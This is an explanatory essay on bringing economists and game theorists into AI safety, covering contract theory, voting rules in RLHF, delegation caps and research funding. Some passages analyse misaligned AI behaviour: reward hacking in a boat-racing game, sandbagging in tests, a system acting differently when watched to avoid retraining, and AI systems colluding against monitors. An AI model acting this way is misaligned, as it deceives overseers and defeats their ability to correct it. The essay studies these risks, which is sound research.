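# Bringing economists and game theorists into AI safety: methods and results

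## Who is being recruited, and how to judge the result

AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from several systems interacting. For example, a developer might check before releasing a model whether it would help someone attack a power grid. Since the mid-2010s, funders, universities and government institutes have tried to recruit economists and game theorists, often ones with no earlier interest in the field. In *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's AI Security Institute calls for proposals from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

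The argument for recruiting economists and game theorists is that several problems in AI safety resemble ones that economists have studied for decades. A planner who overestimates the resemblance will fund theorems about the wrong kind of agent.

### Delegation, games and votes

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows better than the homeowner how long the job took. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the principal-agent relationship with AI alignment. It uses the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a learning system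 for points. The system learned to score well by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designers had, in effect, written an incomplete contract. Contracts between people are nearly always incomplete. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop. Drafters fail to foresee a contingency, find it too costly to write down, or cannot describe it in terms that a court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these to a reason why designers misspecify rewards. If they are right, wrong rewards are routine and mostly unavoidable, and the useful question is how to design the best incomplete contract, which contract theorists already study.

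The two authors acknowledge a weakness in the parallel. A builder has his own interests, whereas an AI system gets its goal from the designer, so it seems at first that nobody needs an incentive to behave. They reply that a conflict of interest begins as soon as the reward as written differs from what people value, because success for the system is then measured differently from success for the designer.

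Delegation in this sense involves one system and one owner. With many owners and many systems, the situation becomes a game, meaning that each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Suppose two petrol stations each set a high or a low price. If both set high prices, each earns 10, and if both set low prices, each earns 5. If only one sets a low price, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. Low prices at both stations are an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, because a station that raised its price by itself would drop from 5 to 2.

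*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in such situations by the agents' incentives. Agents may fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (miscoordination) or different goals (conflict), or they may cooperate when people want them to compete (collusion). Collusion is the least speculative of the three. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level, and cites similar evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

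The most important claim for recruitment in Hammond and colleagues' report is that aligning each agent with its own owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Two trading agents can each obey their owners perfectly and still ruin both owners. Even good work on one system at a time does nothing to solve this problem. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, and how they can help people cooperate. For example, it might involve getting two firms' delivery robots to share a narrow pavement.

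Social choice theory studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision, such as choosing a site for a library from residents' rankings of three sites. It applies to the way developers train language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of its answers. For example, an annotator might pick the better of two replies to a medical question. A second model learns to predict these choices and gives each reply a score. When annotators disagree because they value different things, a single score has to represent all of them, so the developer has adopted a voting rule, knowingly or not.

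The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules elect three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time, and here the majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest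 victory, A's over B, so B wins.

A cleverer rule cannot avoid the difficulty entirely either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship satisfies all four of these reasonable demands: accept any set of rankings, return a consistent ranking, respect unanimity, and compare two options only by how people rank those two.

Which rule do developers use? Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the answer. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer y′. With unlimited comparisons, and a score that can vary freely for each answer, standard reward learning ranks answers exactly by

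Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ y′)],

the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a randomly drawn alternative. That is the Borda count. With the 23 voters above as annotators, and each pair equally likely to come up, training would favour C, which only six of them put first. Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, and this turns the rule into Copeland's, which counts majority contests won; on these ballots every option wins one, and the result is a three-way tie. Real training data are sparse and real reward models cannot score each answer freely, so the equivalence holds only roughly in practice. Still, a developer who had never heard of Borda has been applying something close to his rule.

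### Three groups under one name

"Economists and game theorists" covers at least three sets of people who sit in different departments and read different journals.

Economic theorists are researchers, usually in economics departments, who build mathematical models of incentives and markets. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are examples. One of their tools is mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, for instance, nobody gains by misstating what the object is worth to them. Another tool is information design, the study of what to reveal, and to whom, to influence decisions. A university that replaces letter grades with pass or fail, for example, changes whom employers hire. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's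 list of problems for such researchers, includes the questions of what a strategic AI model would choose to reveal to its overseers and which rules would make it reveal more.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show what a theorist can do with such a problem. They first had to change the textbook model so that the designer does not know the agent's preferences, abilities or information. The agent also takes actions as well as reporting information, and rewarding it need not cost money, unlike paying a worker. One of their applications is sandbagging, in which a capable model deliberately does badly in tests. The designer wants the action a to match the state of the world θ, so its payoff is −(a − θ)², while the AI system's is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. The designer tests the system, which can hide a capability but cannot fake one, and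 then decides which actions to permit.

The result depends on how capability and bias are related. If more capable systems are less biased, a capable system that feigned weakness would be taken for a biased one and lose freedom of action, so the designer does as well as if she had known everything from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, they gain by feigning weakness. The test reports are then useless, and the designer can do no better than offer every system the same set of permitted actions. The theorem shows when testing can screen out misalignment, but not which case real models fall into. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylised and hope for more serious empirical work later.

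Algorithmic game theorists usually work in computer science departments and study games, markets and voting with computational tools. Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon and Ariel Procaccia at Harvard are examples. They can work out which voting rule an idealised version of a training procedure amounts to, as in the Borda result, and can ask whether a better rule is feasible to compute. They are also closer to AI developers. Conitzer and colleagues, for example, published their paper at a machine-learning conference. But they observed in it that few computational social choice researchers had connected their subject to the alignment of modern systems, even though the field had held a workshop every two years since 2006 and many of its researchers counted themselves part of the AI community. By June 2026 there was enough such work for Halpern and colleagues to survey.

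Applied economists and macroeconomists estimate or model how technology affects jobs, growth and competition. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists have so far treated AI largely as a tool in production. Much of the newer interest concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Systems that could do most paid work would qualify. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, name nine grand challenges, including safety risks, growth, income distribution and geoeconomics. These economists can contribute to safety mostly through policy, and their skills give them no particular advantage in designing a reward function. Siegmann (2023), in *Economics and AI Risk*, separates governance from the controllability of AI systems. She includes under governance when to restrict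 a technology, how competition rules affect safety, and how to forecast capabilities. Her model for forecasting is climate economics, where estimates of the social cost of carbon sharpened the policy debate.

A programme can therefore do well with one group and miss the others without its organisers noticing. For example, Arrow was an economist, but the workshop behind Conitzer and colleagues' paper led to a list of twelve authors who come mainly from computer science and philosophy. Only one lists an economics centre, as his second affiliation. Economists may have attended without becoming authors, and the organisers may not have wanted them, but a funder who did would have had to look elsewhere.

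These groups also face different barriers. The forum post *Alignment problems for economists* reports conversations with economists who liked the subject but saw it as a career risk, because they did not know the computer science and doubted that their usual journals would take the work. A 2026 guide, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, adds that economists like to study trade-offs, so a model that ends in catastrophe may be hard to publish. These problems are smaller for algorithmic game theorists. Macroeconomists can publish on AI and growth without trouble, and may never move on to safety.

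### What counts as a result

Four levels of result will serve for judging these efforts.

1. A paper. Bergemann and colleagues' is one, and it acknowledges a grant from the Alignment Project.
2. Further work by people the programme did not pay, such as a doctoral student elsewhere who extends the sandbagging model to a system tested many times.
3. Use by developers or governments. A company that changed how it combines annotators' judgements because of the Borda result would count.
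4. Researchers who stay in the field, for example a theorist still working on alignment three years after the grant ran out.

Uptake means use of a result by AI developers, evaluators, governments or researchers whom the programme did not pay. It includes both further work by outsiders and use by developers or governments. The levels do not follow a strict order, since someone can stay in AI safety for a decade without producing anything that a developer uses.

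Attendance ranks below all four. It shows that people heard about a topic, but they also go to workshops for the company and the travel. Participant surveys are little better. They record intentions when enthusiasm is highest, and only from people who chose to attend and to answer. A theorist may sincerely write that she plans to work on alignment, then return to a department that promotes people for articles in economics journals.

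Even a result at the highest level might have happened without the programme. A programme's counterfactual effect is whatever happened that would not have happened without it. If a grant pays for a paper that its author would have written anyway, the effect is nil. Conitzer's career shows how hard this effect is to establish. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the 2015 announcement of grants to 37 teams, lists his project to build moral judgement into AI systems using game theory and social choice theory. He later received $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) to set up a research lab, led the social choice paper, and advised on Hammond and colleagues' report. He is a clear success by the test of staying in the field. But he was publishing on the computational side of voting as early as 2002, and he might well have ended up doing the same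 work without the 2015 grant.

Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 to that first round of grants, reviewed the results about a year and a half into the projects. By then, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy offered these figures only as a rough idea of how many researchers had encountered the subject, and thought its own money had probably added little to them, since the round would have gone ahead regardless. It judged nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened without the round, and four others especially likely to help the field grow. Eight more grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done something similar anyway.

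Daniel Dewey, who made several of those judgements, had helped to run the round and had low confidence in them because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. It is also unclear which projects the extra money paid for. About eight of the 37 were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, but the organisers might have funded some of them anyway by trimming the other grants. Another concern in the review, which applies to every programme of this kind, is that researchers may describe work they would have done anyway in the language of AI safety. This is more plausible because many of the projects ran on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Money on that scale may supplement existing work more often than it starts new research.

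A funder would learn far more by following the applicants who narrowly missed out than by counting papers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, 101 proposals reached the final stage of the Alignment Project's first round and 60 received funding. If most of the other 41 teams do the research anyway, the grants led to less additional research than the list of awards suggests. The comparison would be imperfect, since reviewers presumably picked the stronger proposals.

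### Milestones, 2015–2026

The Future of Life Institute announced its first grants in July 2015. The first workshop called *Cooperative AI* at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, met on 12 December 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation became public on 4 May 2021, and its grant for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon began the same year. Berkeley hosted the workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety in December 2023. The UK AI Security Institute published *Announcing the Alignment Project* on 30 July 2025, and the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* met at Stanford on 18 and 19 September. The British government announced the Alignment Project's first 60 awards on 20 February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and thinks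 it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Bergemann and colleagues released their paper on 2 September 2026.

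## Stating alignment problems in economists' terms

An economist who wants to work on alignment will find that most open problems assume some computer science. *Alignment problems for economists*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests finding the parts of alignment that need little machine learning, writing each one up as a self-contained problem, and giving economists the collection. The reasoning is that economists have relevant skills they would otherwise use on something else, so even a modest contribution from them is a gain.

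Economists who saw such work as a career risk influenced the requirements for a suitable problem. The problem need not be important, but it should lead to a paper that an economics journal would take, and it should not rely much on machine-learning tools. Ideally it also has nothing specific to do with human extinction, which some economists find an embarrassing subject. Solving the problem should take much longer than explaining it, because if explaining it is 90% of the work, packaging it for economists saves little work.

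The post distinguishes economists who know some machine learning or computer science from those who know none. Its author doubts that suitable problems exist for the second group, apart perhaps from a few in mechanism design or social choice. This is awkward because the proposal is meant for people who lack the computer science. The author had no list yet, only examples, such as finding rules that would lead an AI system with unwanted goals to tell the truth. A commenter objected that the requirements seemed to select problems of low impact. The objection seems right, since one of the requirements is explicit that impact is unnecessary.

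### The Institute's list

The UK AI Security Institute wrote the kind of list the post lacked, possibly without having read the post. Its agenda in economic theory has fourteen subproblems under four headings, each with a reason why the subject matters and a reading list.

Several questions under information design concern debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge decides who is right. Another question builds on Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, which shows why suspicion alone does not protect a listener. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. A prosecutor then commits to an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. A flagged defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty,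 so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works. The Institute wants to know whether an overseer facing a manipulative AI system could do better than this judge, for example by limiting the form the system's messages can take.

Robust mechanism design is the study of rules that still work when the designer is wrong about the agent. Here the main worry is that AI systems will have capabilities nobody anticipated. One subproblem is training a system to pursue only near-term goals. This gives it less incentive to accumulate power but may also make it less useful, and the Institute asks how that trade-off works.

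Bounded rationality means limited reasoning ability. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's AI models or calculate what a perfect reasoner would do, but future systems may not behave like either. The Institute asks whether debate still works under other models of bounded rationality, and what "more capable" should mean when weaker AI models supervise stronger ones.

The last heading covers games between agents that can read each other's code. An AI system might make a promise believable by showing another system part of its program, whereas a firm cannot inspect a rival manager's intentions. This could help the two systems cooperate, or help them collude against the people who set one to monitor the other. The usual equilibrium concepts may not fit such agents (program equilibrium is one replacement), and nobody has settled what it would mean for two AI models to be independent.

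The list meets some of the forum post's requirements. It starts from papers that theorists know, such as Crawford and Sobel's on cheap talk, but it still requires some computer science. A newcomer has to learn how debate works and what a control evaluation is (a contest in which one team tries to make an untrusted AI system cause harm and another tries to prevent it). In practice, the Institute has written for economists who already know some computer science or are willing to learn it.

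### Contracts with gaps

For an economist's framing of alignment, the Institute recommends Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who matched the gaps in contracts to errors in reward functions. People writing a contract may overlook a contingency, just as developers may overlook a side effect when designing a reward. They may also omit a term because no court could verify it, as developers may omit a goal because no known technique can teach it. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more, much as a developer may release a system and plan to revise its reward later.

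Some of the analogy's predictions go against an engineer's instincts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for a measurable task can draw effort away from a task that nobody can measure. Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car might reward speed less than she could, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward. Another remedy from the same literature is to sell the firm to the agent, so that he bears all the consequences of his decisions. For a system that labels photographs on a social network, this would mean also rewarding it for wider results, such as advertising revenue and the absence of bad press. The two remedies are hard to combine, since one weakens measurable rewards and the other adds more of them. Which is better depends on how closely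 the available measures track what people want, which cannot be determined from the analogy.

Other predictions concern systems that can resist their designers. One is that a system's willingness to ask for guidance could indicate how aligned it is, since a misaligned system gives up more by accepting the action a human prefers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a misaligned system could defeat this test by asking only when little is at stake.

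Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the most important lesson comes from law. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and does not mention a vase that later appears in her path. She walks around it anyway, because if she broke it she might lose money, damage her reputation or feel guilty. Courts and customs fill the gap in her contract. A robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need such outside sources of norms. A simple rule against breaking things would not be enough, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. The argument is by analogy, with no experiments behind it. A present-day language model has learned from human writing that people avoid breaking vases, but it might still break one if its reward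 favoured speed.

### A cap on what the AI may do

Delegation is easier to quantify. Suppose an AI system decides what fraction of a budget to spend on repairing a software fault. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the AI observes it. If the AI spends a, the human loses (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The AI prefers a = θ + b, an overspend of b. The human cannot pay it to behave differently and can only choose which actions to permit.

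This kind of model goes back to Bengt Holmström's work of 1977 and 1984. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) credits him with describing the basic tension between letting an agent look for the best option and stopping the agent from pursuing its own aims too aggressively. Bergemann and colleagues use the same formulas in their sandbagging example.

The human has three obvious choices. She can decide alone, in which case the best she can do is a = 0.5, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. She can give the AI a free hand and lose b² every time. Or she can impose a cap c, so that the AI spends θ + b when that is below c and spends c otherwise. She then loses b² whenever θ is below c − b, and (c − θ)² when it is higher. Averaging over all values of θ gives

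L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1,

which simplifies to

L(c) = b²c + (1 − c)³/3 − 2b³/3.

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. That is the best cap for any b up to 1/2, and the expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3.

With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029, compared with 0.040 without a cap. The cap binds when θ exceeds 0.6, and 0.8 is the average right action over that range. The cap never increases the loss, because every θ between 0.6 and 1 is within 0.2 of 0.8.

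| Bias b | Human decides alone | Free hand | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.3, the human would rather decide alone than let the AI spend without limit, but letting it spend up to a cap is better than either. At 0.5, the AI always spends up to the cap, so delegation is worthless. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) describes how to recover some of the value of delegation when there are two decisions, by fixing the total and letting the agent choose the split. This works because an AI that wants to overspend equally on two repairs has no reason to distort the division between them.

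The human needs to know b to set the cap. If she instead thinks biases of 0 and 0.4 are equally likely, the average bias is still 0.2, but the best single cap drops from 0.8 to about 0.72 because it depends on the average of b² rather than the average of b.

She also needs to know how often each θ occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who doesn't know this and therefore judges each rule by its worst case. The cap of 0.8 doesn't help her, because the largest possible loss is 0.04 with or without it. No other fixed set of permitted actions lowers that loss, but a lottery over sets can. The best lottery always permits a low default action, always forbids the actions just above it, and usually adds a higher range with random limits. It reduces the worst-case expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b = 0.5, but only from 0.04 to 0.039 when b =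 0.2. So two people facing the same AI system, with the same bias, could reasonably give it quite different permissions.

### Where the translation fails

The example treats the AI's bias b as fixed. An employer has to take a worker's tastes largely as given, but a developer can change an AI system's preferences by training it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that most economic models omit this possibility. A developer facing a bias of 0.2 would therefore naturally try to train it away and use the cap for whatever remains. But a system that knows it is in training may want to avoid modification. It could choose θ exactly while its developer is watching and θ + b after release, so the developer would measure a bias of zero and impose no cap.

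In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whose goals should count. The example has one human with one loss function, but a real system involves developers, users and people who never agreed to its use, and they may disagree about θ.

Payment is another difficulty, because the textbook agent works for wages and an AI system does not. Carlier and Davidson, in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?*, think this matters little, since a modeller could replace the wage with something else the AI wants, such as computing power. This seems to understate the difficulty. An employer can safely assume that a builder wants money, but part of the developer's task is to find out what a given AI system wants.

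Delegation models avoid the problem because they involve no payment. They assume instead that the limits hold, so an AI with a cap of 0.8 cannot spend 0.9 in the model. As Carlier and Davidson observe, this amounts to assuming that people can confine an AI system, which is one of the main things in dispute.

The human may not even know what the AI can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies the equivalent problem for employers. In the model, an employer knows some of the actions open to a worker, suspects there are others, and judges every contract by its worst case. Carroll proved that the best contract by this standard pays the worker a fixed share of output.

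In the example from his shorter account, *Robust Incentives for Effort*, the worker has a known action that produces 90 on average and costs him 10 in effort. If he is paid a third of the output, he gains 30 − 10 = 20 from it. He will take an unforeseen action only if it also gives him at least 20. The employer keeps two thirds of the output, twice his pay, so she can count on at least 40 whatever he does. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* later showed that she can sometimes guarantee far more by drawing the contract at random, though each contract in the lottery should still be linear.

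Carroll's result assumes that pay cannot fall below zero and that output has a lowest possible value, which he sets at zero. The Institute stresses that this excludes actions like sabotage. Suppose the worker finds an action that costs him no effort, produces 100 nine times in ten, and destroys 10,000 the rest of the time. His expected pay is 30, so he prefers it to the known action. The employer expects 60 from the good outcomes and −1,000 from the bad one, a loss of 940. She could instead pay him a share of everything above −10,000, but then she pays him even when he produces nothing. Carroll's formula gives a best guarantee of about −535 for this contract, so she would do better to hire nobody.

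For an AI system that might cause a disaster, the Institute therefore asks instead how much usefulness a designer should give up to lower the probability of harm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives part of an answer. Delegating to a misaligned system can be rational in a particular context, but delegating everything is rational only if the system is almost perfectly aligned. Giving a system more options may make it more valuable, or much more dangerous if some of those options are terrible.

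### Words that mislead

The two fields share much of their vocabulary and often mean different things by it.

| Word | To an economist | To an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A party with its own interests who acts for someone else | A system that takes actions, whoever it acts for |
| Reward | Something the agent values, which it gets for a result | A number that training uses to adjust the system |
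| Cooperative | Of games: the players can make binding agreements | Often: human and machine share a goal |
| Contract | An enforceable agreement | Often a metaphor for the goals a designer builds in |
| Rent | A gain beyond what it takes to secure someone's services | Rarely used |

The term "reward" probably causes the most confusion. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, an agent has its own preferences and the designer adds a reward on top. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the reward function as the system's goal. A theorist who misses this difference will misunderstand what needs to be aligned. Bergemann and colleagues also use "interpretability" to mean how uncertain the designer is about an AI system's bias, while most AI researchers use it to mean the study of what happens inside a network.

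Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call AI design cooperative because the designer and the machine share a goal, at least in principle. The term is broader in the name of the research field Cooperative AI, which also covers parties whose goals conflict.

The economist Robin Hanson describes an agent as "someone you pay to assist you" in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the term to language-model systems, where the principal can also be a language model. They argue that AI researchers have been inventing new terms for behaviour that economists named long ago. A model that hides its characteristics before it gets a task is a case of adverse selection, and one that misbehaves unobserved afterwards is a case of moral hazard. Using the economists' terms gives AI researchers access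 to decades of work, but the remedies in that work may not work on language models. In Rauba and colleagues' illustration, a bonus for finding gold persuades a miner to work hard, but a language model has no obvious use for a bonus.

The comments under Carlier and Davidson's post show how much time these misunderstandings take up, even among interested people who are trying to understand one another. One reader could not see why imperfect monitoring would give an agent a rent if the employer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson conceded the point and changed their claim that agents "will" get rents to "could". Another exchange turned on whether a "contract" with an AI system meant a legal document or the system's motivations.

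### Tidy models of the wrong thing

The commenter who expected low-impact problems had reason to worry. The easiest way to write a problem that is simple to state, publishable in an economics journal and free of computer science is to take a standard model and relabel the agent as an AI.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a future in which automated systems gradually gain influence until people lose control. Hanson answered that this did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Carlier and Davidson then searched that literature, consulted contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, the case that matters most for advanced AI. They also found that results often depend on fine details of the model, and that most models assume the principal knows everything the agent could do. They concluded that the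 literature neither supports Christiano's scenario nor counts against it.

Hanson replied that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory, and that if a principal's ignorance matters, someone should model it. Carlier and Davidson said that the economists they had asked expected little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson answered that supply and demand is also simple, but still useful.

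Hanson is right that simplicity is no defect. But Carlier and Davidson are more convincing about accidents, because a model that takes the list of possible actions as an input cannot show whether the list omits a catastrophic one. The delegation example has the same limitation. It gives the right cap for a known bias, but refining it would not show how biased any real system is or whether the cap would hold. Other questions suit economists much better. Carlier and Davidson suggest studying how much AI agents could gain at their principals' expense as tasks become harder to monitor, and how much competition would limit those gains, given how easily developers can copy an AI system.

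The Institute's list names a standard assumption that fails for AI in its entries on linear contracts and on AI systems that know they are in training, so an economist who answers them has to change the model. Other entries could more easily be answered with a familiar paper under a new title. One is simply the question of how to think about which actions a contract can and cannot cover when the agent may be misaligned. Anyone writing such a list could name the assumption to drop in every entry and add what to measure to test whether the answer applies to real systems. For the sandbagging model, someone would have to measure whether more capable systems are more or less biased, and a theorist would need a machine-learning colleague to do that.

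## Holding workshops: cooperative AI and social choice

Organisers have mostly used workshops to bring well-stated problems to people who can solve them. The Cooperative AI workshops at NeurIPS covered almost any research on cooperation, from bridge-playing programs to international relations, and mainly helped to build an organisation. At a smaller workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, 27 people spent three days discussing only what social choice theory can do for the ethics and safety of AI. This led to a well-known paper within four months.

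### The broad meeting

The first Cooperative AI workshop took place online in a single day. The organisers had set out its agenda in a background paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), first drafted in August 2019. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's record, researchers from DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto opened the workshop and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz closed it. In the programme, the organisers promised speakers from economics, among other fields, but none of the five keynote speakers came from an economics department. Two were computer scientists, one was a political scientist, one was a law professor (Gillian Hadfield, who also studies markets) and one worked on ethics at DeepMind.

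The political scientist James Fearon gave the talk closest to economic theory, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*. He distinguished mechanism design from equilibrium selection, which means reaching a good outcome in a game whose rules are fixed.

The organisers' page lists 26 workshop papers, most of them in multi-agent learning or computational game theory, on subjects such as the board game Diplomacy. A few are closer to AI safety. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer wrote about people who send agents to play a game on their behalf, and another group studied an AI system that assists several people at once.

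The second workshop, on 14 December 2021, was larger and no closer to economics. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops*, its five organisers were all AI researchers. So were five of the six invited speakers, and the sixth was an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics. The organisers accepted 35 papers, only one of which has "principal-agent" in its title. They also matched junior researchers with senior ones who would comment on a draft, which helps doctoral students but does little for economics professors.

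The clearest result of these meetings is a network of people. Four of the Cooperative AI Foundation's six listed trustees spoke at the 2020 workshop, and all seven of its advisers organised, reviewed for or spoke at one of the first two workshops. It is harder to tell whether the meetings influenced research. Ariel Procaccia and Nika Haghtalab both spoke in 2021 and later published on voting theory and RLHF. But Procaccia's talk was about randomness in democracy and Haghtalab's was about incentives in collaborative machine learning, and both already worked where computer science meets economics.

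Later activity at NeurIPS kept the same emphasis. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 *Concordia Contest*, which offered contestants $33,000 of computing support, aimed mainly to build a community of researchers on cooperation among language models. The NeurIPS meetings probably did well at building such a community, but they did poorly at recruiting economists, and it is not obvious that anyone designed them for that.

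### Three days in Berkeley

Conitzer, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research organised the Berkeley workshop. The workshop's page lists all 27 participants. They included specialists in voting theory and people who trained language models, such as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI and Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI. At least one participant, Marcus Pivato, publishes in economics, and his work on voting has appeared in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics*.

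According to its acknowledgements, the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues "grew out of" the workshop, which a grant from Open Philanthropy made possible. Nine of the twelve authors are on the list of participants. The other three are Stuart Russell, Bob Jacobs and Emanuel Tewolde, a member of Conitzer's lab. The paper was public by April 2024.

Its main proposal is to make the voting rule explicit. In ordinary RLHF, one annotator ranks some answers and the ranking is used directly for training. Conitzer and colleagues would have a jury rank the same answers, merge the rankings with a deliberately chosen rule, and train on the result. In another version, the developer models how each kind of person would rate an answer and simulates a representative population, which could correct for an unrepresentative pool of annotators.

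The paper also shows why the rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, and somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Each floor gets 26% of first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Near-copies like this are common among a chatbot's possible answers, though rare among restaurants.

Annotators may also exaggerate. If one person thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first person can drag the average down to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, so an annotator gains nothing by lying. Researchers have since turned this idea into a training method. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a learner by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses a median to limit what annotators gain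 from false reports. (Thomas Kleine Buening had won a best-paper award at the 2021 NeurIPS workshop.)

### Why one score follows Borda

A small example shows why standard reward learning ranks answers by Borda count. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) uses the same split with five people and three colours.

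The developer asks about each pair equally often. Answer A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, while B always beats C. Training then fits the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the chance of someone preferring y to z at σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, so training picks the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

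At the best fit, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. Setting the slope with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z), with both sums over the other answers z.

The right side is the total of y's actual win rates, which is 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The left side is the total that the scores predict. Training can therefore get single contests wrong as long as it gets each answer's total right. Adding a half to both sides, for y against itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher total must have a higher score. The scores therefore rank answers by these totals, which is the same as ranking them by Borda count.

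With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| Contest | Annotators' choices | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

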